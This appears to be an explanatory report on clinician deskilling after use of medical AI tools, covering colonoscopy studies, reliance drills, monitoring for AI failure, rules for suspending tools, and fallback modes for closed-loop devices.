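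In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are better protected against bowel cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the AI switched on and off automatically on different days. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three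 months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the tool arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for referral (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

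Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free slots for patients on their waiting lists. The patients may therefore have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of them. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to check this.

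The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, so about two-thirds of the overall fall came from the five women. With so few doctors, this is weak evidence of a difference between men and women.

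Examinations with AI in the same months had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. Either the doctors had become less careful even with the AI on, or the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

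### Newer studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The study recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 examinations. The inexperienced doctors had performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the experienced ones more than 1,000.

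| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate at the start. Among experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely for them, although the two studies counted different things. The result for inexperienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations after the removal, and because the group gained well over a year of experience during the study, which could hide a loss.

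Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone, because the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, the Polish result is closer to how doctors would perform in the first days of an outage, and the Norwegian result is closer to how they would perform in the weeks that follow.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues fits this explanation less well. Its doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period, but their detection rate without it did not fall, and those who started with high rates improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI. It also states that the Polish fall was largest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in the Polish study were very experienced.

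Clinicians may therefore lose skill after using AI, but this has not been established. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the Polish result as a "signal", its term for evidence from single studies or from designs open to confounding.

The Polish figures also give hospitals reason to doubt that a small quota of unaided work would preserve doctors' skill. After the tool arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. If their skill did fall, it fell despite far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule. Changed habits of attention would then be a more likely cause than lack of practice. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. Doctors could keep that habit when they work without AI.

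### Telling lost skills from skills never learned

Abdulnour's group distinguished three kinds of harm, deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling, which need different tests. Deskilling shows up as a fall from the clinician's own earlier score, so the hospital has to measure clinicians before it introduces the AI. A trainee who never acquired the skill has no earlier score, so the hospital has to compare them with the standard for their stage of training.

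Mis-skilling is harder to detect because the trainee's average score may look normal while the errors cluster where the AI is weak. For example, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which AI did not significantly improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas. A trainee who has learned to look for the AI's marks instead of for growths could do well on ordinary adenomas and miss these lesions. A test of unaided skill should therefore include cases that the AI tends to get wrong.

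Clinicians don't need to keep every skill. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less once a tool reliably does it and turn to other tasks. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or misleading. The fallback plan should determine which abilities those are.

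### Ways to keep unaided skill

Pilots keep up their manual skills by flying by hand on routine flights when workload is low or the weather is good. Ong and colleagues want medicine to consider a similar minimum of unaided practice. A radiology department could switch the AI off for one list a week, at a quiet time and with a second reader available. This takes little staff time, but patients on that list lose whatever benefit the AI offers. Clinicians could instead record their own answer before seeing the AI's, which gives them practice on every case without depriving any patient of the tool. This approach doesn't work for colonoscopy, where the AI has to mark growths while the doctor is looking.

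Regular benchmarking would show whether the practice is enough. Ong and colleagues cite the UK's diabetic eye screening programme as one of the few examples in medicine. It regularly tests the diagnostic performance of its graders, who examine photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Most other clinicians face no comparable test after their specialty exams. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as two separate indicators, because a good combined result can hide a decline in unaided skill.

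Benchmarking one person on ordinary cases is slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations before the fall and 800 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period. Stored images with known answers are much more efficient because half of them can show disease. The work is mainly in assembling new sets, since clinicians may remember the old ones.

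Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. They cite evidence that people learn more shallowly with AI tools than through their own research, but it comes from an experiment that compared language models with web searches and did not test clinical training. In the Norwegian study, inexperienced doctors were the only group whose results improved with AI, so their patients would lose the most from delayed access. However, that study included no complete beginners, since every doctor had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies. In a letter published alongside van de Sande's, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest the milder measure of periodic sessions in which trainees work with the AI off.

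### What hospitals can take from airline simulators

Airlines also prepare pilots for problems they rarely meet on real flights. In line-oriented flight training, a crew flies a complete, realistic flight in a simulator. The instructor introduces a problem, such as a failed instrument, and does not step in while the crew deals with it. Afterwards, they discuss what each person noticed, said and did. The training covers situation awareness and teamwork as well as handling the aircraft.

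According to Ong and colleagues, the European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years, an average of 16 hours a year, although requirements vary by jurisdiction. A department with 40 doctors would need 640 hours a year to meet the same requirement. That is more than a third of one full-time doctor's working time, not counting instructors and equipment. A hospital with ten AI tools could not provide that much training for each one, so it would have to concentrate on tasks where an AI failure could cause serious harm before anyone noticed.

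Hospitals would also need different simulators. Medicine already uses simulation for rare emergencies. Eye surgeons, for example, practise for vitreous loss, a complication of cataract surgery in which the jelly inside the eye escapes, but Ong and colleagues describe such drills as mostly ad hoc. According to the summary in Eye News, they recommend simulation environments for complete non-surgical workflows. A fairly simple simulator for a reading room could consist of a separate copy of the image viewer, stored cases, and a way to change or remove the AI's output.

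The scenarios would differ from those used to train pilots because many AI failures trigger no alarm. A hospital would need to collect examples of how its own tools have failed, and include nurses, radiographers and IT staff in the exercise, because they may have to report the fault or switch the tool off. It would also have to cover participants' shifts. Manfredi, Annicchiarico and Gravante (2026), in *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, argue that training should cover appropriate reliance on automation and readiness to take back direct control. They base this mainly on work on robotic surgery and don't test a training programme.

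### Reliance drills

Ong and colleagues also propose unannounced "surprise breaks" from AI, citing *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024). The drill in that paper instead leaves the AI on and secretly makes its advice worse. A hospital needs to practise both, using surprise breaks to test whether clinicians can work alone and reliance drills to test whether they notice wrong advice.

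Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. They compare their drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. A drill has five steps:

1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The organisers choose mistakes that matter but are not too obvious. They can edit the output by hand or instruct a language model to mislead the user. In one example, a model told to do so gave a convincing but false explanation of a heart sound.
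2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill during normal work is more realistic, but a separate test environment is safer. The organisers should favour safety where decisions are urgent or irreversible. A manager can time the drill to avoid emergencies, and some doctors can have the power to suspend it.
3. **Run the drill.** Staff know that they should report AI errors, but not when a drill will happen. Someone who reports every planted mistake passes. Anyone who misses one has to stop, and the organisers flag them as possibly over-reliant.
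4. **Check for harm.** The organisers correct any effects of the false advice and watch for anxiety or low morale. They hold a debriefing so that people do not start rejecting good advice or switch to unmonitored AI tools.
5. **Correct over-reliance.** The response starts with a warning and can escalate to a course. If many people fail, the organisation changes the workflow or, in extreme cases, removes the AI.

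One proposed medical drill uses an AI that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. About one draft in 1,000 would contain a planted medical error, and the system would block the email if the doctor tried to send it. Doctors could suspend the drills when a message needed an immediate reply.

The pass rule is too strict for judging individuals. A doctor who sends 40 such emails a day, 220 days a year, would face about nine drills a year. A careful doctor who catches 95% of planted errors would still have a 37% chance of missing at least one of the nine. Missing an error also doesn't prove over-reliance, as Hunter defines it, unless the organisers know how the doctor performs on similar cases without the AI.

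Hunter and colleagues propose a trial of drills with at least 150 medical students, divided into one group without AI, one with AI, and one with AI plus one or two drill questions followed by feedback. Comparing the two AI groups would show whether drills reduce over-reliance and whether they make students reject too much good advice. The paper contains no results from such a trial, so it does not show that drills work.

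### The objection that withholding AI harms patients

If an AI tool helps patients, switching it off so that doctors can practise may harm some of them. In the meta-analysis of 28 trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20%, mainly by finding very small growths. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a similar benefit in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Suppose a clinic performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year, 10% of them without AI, and its unaided detection rate is 28%. If AI would have raised that rate by a fifth, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about six more patients a year.

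Less may be lost when experienced doctors work without AI. The Norwegian study found that AI had no benefit for them, and neither did *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with highly experienced doctors, find any. Budzyń and colleagues add that trials may exaggerate AI's benefit if using it makes doctors worse when they work without it. A hospital should therefore look at its own results before deciding how much unaided work on patients it can justify.

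For image reading, a hospital can avoid most of the problem by using simulated cases or cases that a radiologist has already reported, because no patient then waits for the result or depends on it. Readers may be more careful when they know a case is not live, so their scores probably show their best performance. But a radiologist who can't find a collapsed lung under those conditions is unlikely to find it on a busy night. False output is harder to justify in live care than a planned period without AI, because it puts a deliberate error in front of someone treating a patient. A hospital should keep false output out of live care unless, as in the email example, it can reliably stop the error from reaching the patient.

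### An invented drill for a reading room

The following drill and its numbers are invented. Eight radiologists report chest X-rays with the pneumothorax tool described earlier. The drill runs on a separate copy of the image viewer and uses X-rays that radiologists reported at least six months ago. Later scans or an expert panel have confirmed the answers.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Schedule | One hour per radiologist every three months, in working time, while a colleague covers the live list. Two sessions a year test removal and two test altered output, in an order the radiologists do not know |
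| Removal | The AI works normally for 10 images and then disappears. The radiologist reads another 40 alone, 20 of which show a pneumothorax |
| Pass mark for removal | Finds at least 17 of the 20, with no more than 3 false alarms |
| Altered output | The AI works normally for 20 images and then marks everything as clear. Of the next 30 images, 10 show a pneumothorax |
| Pass mark for altered output | Finds at least 8 of the 10 and reports the fault before the AI has missed 5 |
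| Safeguards | Nothing from the drill can enter a patient's record. Anyone can stop a session if the department needs them. If a radiologist spots something that the original report missed, the duty radiologist checks it the same day and contacts the patient's doctor |
| Debriefing | Straight afterwards, the organiser shows each wrong answer, identifies the altered outputs, and explains how often the real tool is right |
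| After one failed session | Coaching on the missed images and a new set within two weeks |
| After a failed repeat | The radiologist does not read alone when the AI is off, and practises with a supervisor until they pass |
| If three or more radiologists fail in the same quarter | The head of imaging reviews the workflow and the fallback plan, as well as arranging coaching for those who failed |

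A radiologist who finds 95% of pneumothoraces unaided has a 98% chance of finding at least 17 of 20 in a session. If their sensitivity has fallen to 75%, the chance is 23% in one session and 5% in both of the year's AI-removal sessions. These figures assume that the images are independent and ignore the limit on false alarms. Two sessions a year are therefore enough to find most people who need help, but not to measure a small decline.

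The sessions take the eight radiologists a total of 32 hours a year, compared with 128 if each trained as much as a European pilot. The department can also use the results to see how many people it can rely on during an outage. If only five of the eight have passed the removal drill, it should plan its night cover around those five until the others pass.

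## Noticing that the AI is unreliable and deciding to stop using it

Radiologists who pass the removal drill can take over only after someone notices that the tool is failing. Some failures are obvious within minutes. Others can last for months because the software keeps producing normal-looking output, so a hospital needs more than one way to detect them. It also has to decide in advance who may stop using the tool and on what grounds.

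### How each kind of failure shows itself

The delays in this table are rough estimates, since few hospitals have measured them.

| Failure | Signal | Who usually sees it first | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | An error message, or no AI output for anyone | Any user | Minutes |
| Delayed or missing output | Some cases have no result, or the result arrives after the decision | The user, if the screen distinguishes "no result" from "nothing found". Otherwise IT staff | Minutes to days |
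| Case outside the operating limits | A warning, if the software checks the limit. Otherwise only the patient's details | Whoever knows the patient or took the image | Seconds with a warning, possibly never without one |
| Single wrong answer | The output contradicts the patient, the record or a later test | The treating clinician, or whoever reads the later test | Seconds to weeks |
| Drift | A gradual change in alerts, overrides or audit results | Whoever reviews the monitoring data | Months |
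| Silent failure after a software or data change | A sudden change in the same figures, starting on the date of the change | The system owner, if someone tests after every change. Otherwise a clinician who spots a pattern | Hours with a test, weeks or months without one |

Missing output can be more dangerous than a full outage because users may take it for a negative result. If the pneumothorax tool fails to process an image and the viewer shows no mark, the doctor may assume the software found nothing. Yang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Multimodal Oncology Diagnosis*, propose that software stop retrying after a set time, report what kind of error occurred, and then label its result as partial or pass the case to a person. They present these as design requirements and have not tested them.

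Gaps in a patient's data can also falsely reassure clinicians. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a theoretical risk in software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a patient has had few tests, the software may report a low risk because it has too little information. The clinician then sees no reason to order the tests that would have revealed the problem.

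Drift is hard to see from the bedside. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. A nurse who looks after a few patients per shift would probably not notice the difference.

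*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that an average can hide a much larger problem in one group of patients. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's patients are scanned on a new machine, and the AI's accuracy for them falls from 90% to 60%. Overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 87%, which could be mistaken for normal weekly variation. The hospital should therefore break down its results by machine and site as well as by age, sex and ethnicity.

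Hospitals have traditionally relied on clinicians, patients and families to report safety problems. According to *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), this works less well for AI because patients seldom see the software and staff don't always know it is part of their workflow. Someone may also report an AI error as a colleague's mistake. In a survey by ECRI (2026), a US patient safety organisation, 31% of 124 respondents had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure. Most respondents were quality, safety, risk or compliance leaders, whose job includes knowing about such errors. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

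Joyce and colleagues suggest adding an AI flag to the hospital's existing incident forms, a simple button for reporting strange output, and a searchable inventory of every AI tool in use. These are cheap and worth having, but they depend on someone noticing a problem. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI.

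### The pilots' rule and Asiana Flight 214

According to Ong and colleagues, a pilot must know at all times what the automated system is doing. A pilot who no longer understands it reduces the level of automation step by step, or disengages it entirely, and flies manually until the situation is clear again. The pilot doesn't have to prove that the automation is broken, or find out why, before acting. A clinician who cannot account for what an AI is doing could follow the same rule.

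However, people can apply the rule only once they realise that they have lost track of the automation. The crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 did not realise this in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes the sequence of events.

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco too high in good weather. To descend faster, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that instead made the plane start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the automatic throttle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three crew members monitoring the approach noticed the change.

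The airline's procedures required the approach to be stable at 500 feet. At that height, the airspeed had just reached the correct 137 knots but was falling fast, the engines were still at idle, and the plane was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the required 700 or so. The crew should have broken off the landing and climbed away. At about 200 feet they realised that the plane was too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb until it was below 100 feet and no longer able to. The tail struck a sea wall. Three of the 291 passengers died (Ong and colleagues give four).

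Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", quoted in the trade magazine report *NTSB* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014). The investigators also blamed the crash on fatigue, workload, training and poor documentation of the automatic systems.

At 500 feet, the airspeed was correct and only its trend was wrong, so a single reading could have hidden the problem. The crew also delayed after noticing the danger, even though they had a rule for when to abandon the landing. Hospitals should track trends and set triggers in advance for when to stop using an AI tool, because staff who are busy and used to the tool may hesitate as the pilots did.

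The crew at least had an airspeed indicator, which measured the result of the automation independently of it. Clinicians often have no such check, because the correct diagnosis may not be known for weeks, if ever. Ong and colleagues describe how pilots record altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan. The closest equivalent for a clinical AI is to regularly compare its answers with those that people reached without it.

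### Four levels of disengagement

A hospital version of the pilots' rule could have four levels. The triggers below are illustrative, and the roles follow the invented specification for the chest X-ray tool.

| Level | Trigger | Who may act without asking | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one case | The output conflicts with the patient, the record or the operating limits, or the clinician cannot account for it | Any doctor treating the patient. A nurse may hold an AI-prompted order until a doctor has reviewed it | The patient's team. The system owner as well, if the output was clearly wrong |
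| Require a second human check | Three unexplained wrong outputs in a week, or overrides above the control limit explained below | The senior clinician on shift | Everyone using the tool on that shift, and the system owner the same day |
| Suspend in one unit | Audited errors above their limit, missing output that staff cannot reliably spot, or a wrong output that contributed to serious harm | The senior clinician on shift | The unit's staff at once, and the system owner, medical director and other units using the tool within an hour |
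| Switch off everywhere | The same fault in two units, or a fault in something all units share, such as the software version or a data feed | The medical director or an on-call deputy | All units and the IT department at once, the supplier and patient safety team the same day, and the regulator where the law requires it |

Staff don't have to go through the levels in order. If an update has plainly broken the tool for everyone, the on-call deputy should switch it off everywhere without first trying a second check.

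The first level can be hard to use in practice. Scientific American describes a case in which an AI alert led to an order for fluids, and a nurse objected to giving them because the patient's kidneys were compromised. Colleagues took the objection as defiance, at least in the moment. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead. A written right to hold orders would have let the nurse pause this one without first winning an argument.

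At the second level, the second person should judge the case before seeing the AI's output, so that the same wrong mark does not mislead both.

Muting alerts for a few hours is a partial way to stop using an AI, but it can silence alerts that clinicians need. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of a widely used sepsis model made by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. When the researchers simulated muting, the model's AUC fell to 0.53. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Patients who went on to develop sepsis often triggered a false alarm early, which then silenced the later alerts that mattered. The result comes from one regional health system, and local tuning might improve it. A hospital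 should not assume that muting is safe until it has checked this for its own tool.

Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals plan how to pause, modify or retire a tool in an emergency. They also recommend that, if possible, no one serve on both the team that runs a tool and the team that oversees it. Separating the teams is sensible because people who have spent a year introducing a tool may be reluctant to switch it off and may prefer to wait for more data.

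### A monitoring example

Someone has to monitor data to spot several of these triggers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists signals such as clusters of overrides, IT support tickets, alert rates, near-misses and changes in how long work takes. It suggests a weekly or monthly review, with an extra one after an incident, a sudden change or a system update.

A control limit helps reviewers decide when a change is too large to be ordinary variation. For overrides, it is:

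- Upper limit = normal rate + 3 × √(normal rate × (1 − normal rate) ÷ number of alerts)

Suppose clinicians in one unit normally override 10% of 200 weekly alerts. The standard deviation is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above 10%, is about 16.4%. The system owner starts a review if clinicians override 33 or more alerts in a week.

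Chance alone would push the count over this limit in about one week in 340, or once every six or seven years. A hospital that monitors ten such tools should expect a false alarm about every eight months, which is manageable. The limit often misses small changes. If the true override rate rises to 15%, the count has only about a 30% chance of exceeding the limit in any one week.

A review should look at when the increase in overrides began and whether it affects every shift. New doctors, a flu outbreak or a change in the alert's wording can raise overrides even when the AI works as before.

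#### Why over-reliance hides a silent failure

An override chart depends on clinicians to catch the AI's errors, so it works only if they check the alerts. In the next invented example, two units have the same override rate in a normal week, when 20 of the 200 alerts are wrong. A faulty update then raises the number of wrong alerts to 60.

| | Unit that checks alerts | Unit that over-relies on them |
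|---|---|---|
| Normal week: wrong alerts overridden | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Normal week: right alerts overridden | 4 of 180 | 16 of 180 |
| Normal week: override rate | 10% | 10% |
| After the update: wrong alerts overridden | 48 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| After the update: right alerts overridden | 3 of 140 | 12 of 140 |
| After the update: override rate | 25.5% | 12% |
| After the update: wrong alerts followed | 12 | 48 |

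The first unit exceeds the limit immediately. The second usually stays well below it and would exceed it in only about one week in 25, even though its clinicians now follow 48 wrong alerts a week. The chart is therefore less useful in the unit where patients are at greater risk.

#### A blinded audit sample

To get around this, the hospital can have someone judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the clinician's decision. Suppose a reviewer assesses 30 of the 200 alerts each week and normally finds three wrong. The same formula gives an upper limit of about 26%, so eight or more wrong alerts trigger action. After the faulty update, the audit has a 72% chance of triggering action in the first week and 92% within two weeks, in either unit. The audit takes two and a half hours a week, at five minutes a case, and would give a false alarm about once every two and a half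 years.

Auditing alerts cannot reveal patients the AI should have flagged but did not. To find them, the hospital should start from confirmed cases and check whether the AI flagged each one. The chest X-ray department sees about 14 pneumothoraces a week, and the tool normally misses about one in ten. If the department acts whenever the tool misses five or more in a week, it has a 72% chance of noticing within a week that the miss rate has risen to 40%. At least some of the confirmed diagnoses must come from radiologists who did not see the AI's result, or cases missed by both the AI and the radiologist will never enter the count.

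The department's emergency doctors also record an answer before they see the AI's, so the department can chart how often the two differ. Over-reliance on the tool cannot hide a change in that rate unless doctors have stopped looking properly at the images. These checks work only when the right answer is available fairly soon. For a tool that predicts cancer over five years, the hospital would have to rely on expert judgement and on changes in the AI's inputs and outputs.

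### When the AI itself declines to answer

Some AI systems can pass uncertain cases to people, which researchers call abstention. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model that labels a case "indeterminate" and makes no prediction when the patient's data look unfamiliar. Data may look unfamiliar because they contain mistakes or gaps, or because the patient population has changed. The study used data on 515,720 patients from two US health systems.

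Abstention makes some silent failures visible and gives the hospital another figure to monitor. If COMPOSER's share of indeterminate cases doubled in a week, the hospital would know that something about its patients or data had changed. A sudden fall after an update would also be suspicious, because the new version might be answering cases on which it should abstain.

Abstention is limited because it relies on the software to detect its own uncertainty. A harmless skin fold on an X-ray can look just like the edge of a collapsed lung. If the AI was trained on many similar images, nothing about the case is unfamiliar, so it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

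Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. If it passes its 200 least certain cases to clinicians, and 60 of its errors are among them, it answers the other 800 with 40 errors, an error rate of 5% instead of 10%. Clinicians who catch half of those 40 errors let 20 through. But if they check less carefully because the AI now answers only when its certainty is high, and catch only a quarter, they let 30 through. This is a realistic concern, since in one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians did worse when the AI showed high certainty.

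The hospital also needs people to take the 200 cases. If no one is free at night, a case the AI passes on gets no answer, just as if the AI's output were missing. A blinded audit should include both the cases the AI passed on and those it answered with high confidence.

### Documented shutdowns

In one of the best-documented cases, the University of Michigan paused alerts from an earlier version of Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, after nurses reported that it was alerting too often. The pause came between three and four weeks after the university admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

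In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' impression against data from Michigan and three other health systems. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the model raised 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients. Three weeks after those cases, it raised 1,363 a day among 6,634 patients. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

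Wong and colleagues did not assess whether the alerts were accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. Michigan had good reason to pause the model even without proof that it was wrong. Even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff, and many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections, so that response did not necessarily suit patients with COVID-19.

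Charting the alert rate might have led staff to raise the question earlier. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% for nine weeks, then rose to 10.6% in the second week after the first case and 15% in the third. A single hospital's figures would vary more, but a jump to 15% would probably have stood out. The nurses noticed because the alerts became more frequent. If the model had instead stopped flagging patients with sepsis, they would have had fewer interruptions and nothing obvious to complain about.

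More recent cases of "stopping" range from dropping purchased tools to abandoning one before launch. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that US health systems have dropped tools that patients ignored or that Epic's own products made redundant, including a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI fall cameras at Renown. In England, *Trust halts launch of AI tool that lacked NHSE-required sign-off* (HSJ) reports that an NHS trust abandoned a planned trial of ambient voice software after concerns about its accreditation. Because the trust stopped before launch, no clinical team had to work without a tool it had come to depend on.

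The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* describes a lawsuit in which a former leader at the Mayo Clinic alleges that a hospital AI tool with a 67% error rate got past its own safeguards. If the allegation is true, the problem was a failure to act rather than a failure to detect, since someone knew the error rate.

Suppliers and regulators can also intervene through recalls, which may require correcting or removing a product. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) cites a study that linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for devices authorised under similar rules. A hospital that adopts a new device should therefore monitor it most closely in the first year.

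Reuters also describes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years before its maker added AI in 2021. In those three years, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The reports are unconfirmed and do not establish causes, and the current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury. Nobody can tell from these reports whether the risk went up without knowing how many operations used the system before and after the change.

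### Stopping too late and stopping too readily

Stopping too late exposes patients to bad advice. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined the first version of the Epic model in two county emergency departments. The model's sensitivity was too low to be useful, and its specificity was similar to that of a random alert. The alerts were active throughout the period studied, so staff had been receiving interruptions that were hardly more informative than chance.

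Clinicians who stop using an AI too readily can deprive patients of a tool that works. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* links another sepsis model to lower mortality in emergency care. Nurses received its alerts and passed about 55% of them on to physicians, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics in time. The researchers suggest this may explain the fall in deaths. If they are right, switching off such a model after a few false alarms could lead to avoidable deaths.

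A hospital can estimate where the balance lies with a simple formula. It is better to stop when:

- Probability of a fault > gain from a working AI ÷ (gain from a working AI + loss from a faulty AI)

In the earlier example of a recovery, the team made errors in 11% of cases with a working AI and 30% with a faulty one, while clinicians alone made errors in 20%. The gain from a working AI is 9 percentage points and the loss from a faulty one is 10, so the hospital should stop using the AI once it thinks a fault is more than 47% likely (9 ÷ 19). If clinicians alone made errors in only 13% of cases, the gain would be 2 points and the loss 17, and the threshold would be about 11% (2 ÷ 19). A hospital should therefore be much quicker to suspend a tool that adds little. Where some errors do far more harm than others, it should calculate the threshold from harm scores instead of error rates.

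The override chart can help estimate the probability of a fault. Suppose serious faults begin in 1% of weeks and always push overrides above the limit, while chance alone does so in about 0.3% of weeks. More than three-quarters of alarms would then be due to real faults. If harmless causes, such as new staff, trigger the alarm as often as faults do, the share falls to about 44%, just below the 47% threshold. A second human check is then a good first response because it keeps the AI available while the system owner investigates. If the blinded audit also exceeds its limit, the case for suspension is much stronger.

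The threshold also depends on how well clinicians work without the tool. If their skills faded until they made errors in 25% of cases, the gain from a working AI would rise to 14 points and the loss from a faulty one would shrink to 5. The hospital would then do better to keep using the AI until the hospital was 74% sure the tool was faulty.

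## Continuing care without the AI and bringing it back

When a hospital suspends an AI tool, clinicians still have to handle the scans, alerts and prescriptions it helped with. Some medical devices already have a planned fallback for when their automation fails. Ong and colleagues point to closed-loop anaesthesia, in which clinicians have to know the system's operating limits and switch to manual control if the patient goes outside them.

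### What closed-loop devices do when they fail

A closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body and adjusts the treatment by itself. For example, an automated insulin system changes the insulin dose as blood glucose changes, and an anaesthesia system can adjust a drug infusion to the electrical activity of the brain. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines a fallback mode as the state such a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. If a sensor comes loose from a device that delivers a drug, the guidance envisages roughly this sequence:

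1. The device alerts the user and stops adjusting the dose. It can continue to deliver the drug at a preset level.
2. The screen shows why the mode changed, how much drug the patient received under automatic control, the history of vital signs, and how to fix the problem.
3. The user takes over if necessary, and nothing in the device's design should get in the way.
4. Before automatic control resumes, the device asks what treatment the user gave in the meantime, so that its safety limits still hold.

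The last step matters because a device that doesn't know about a dose given by hand could give the patient too much.

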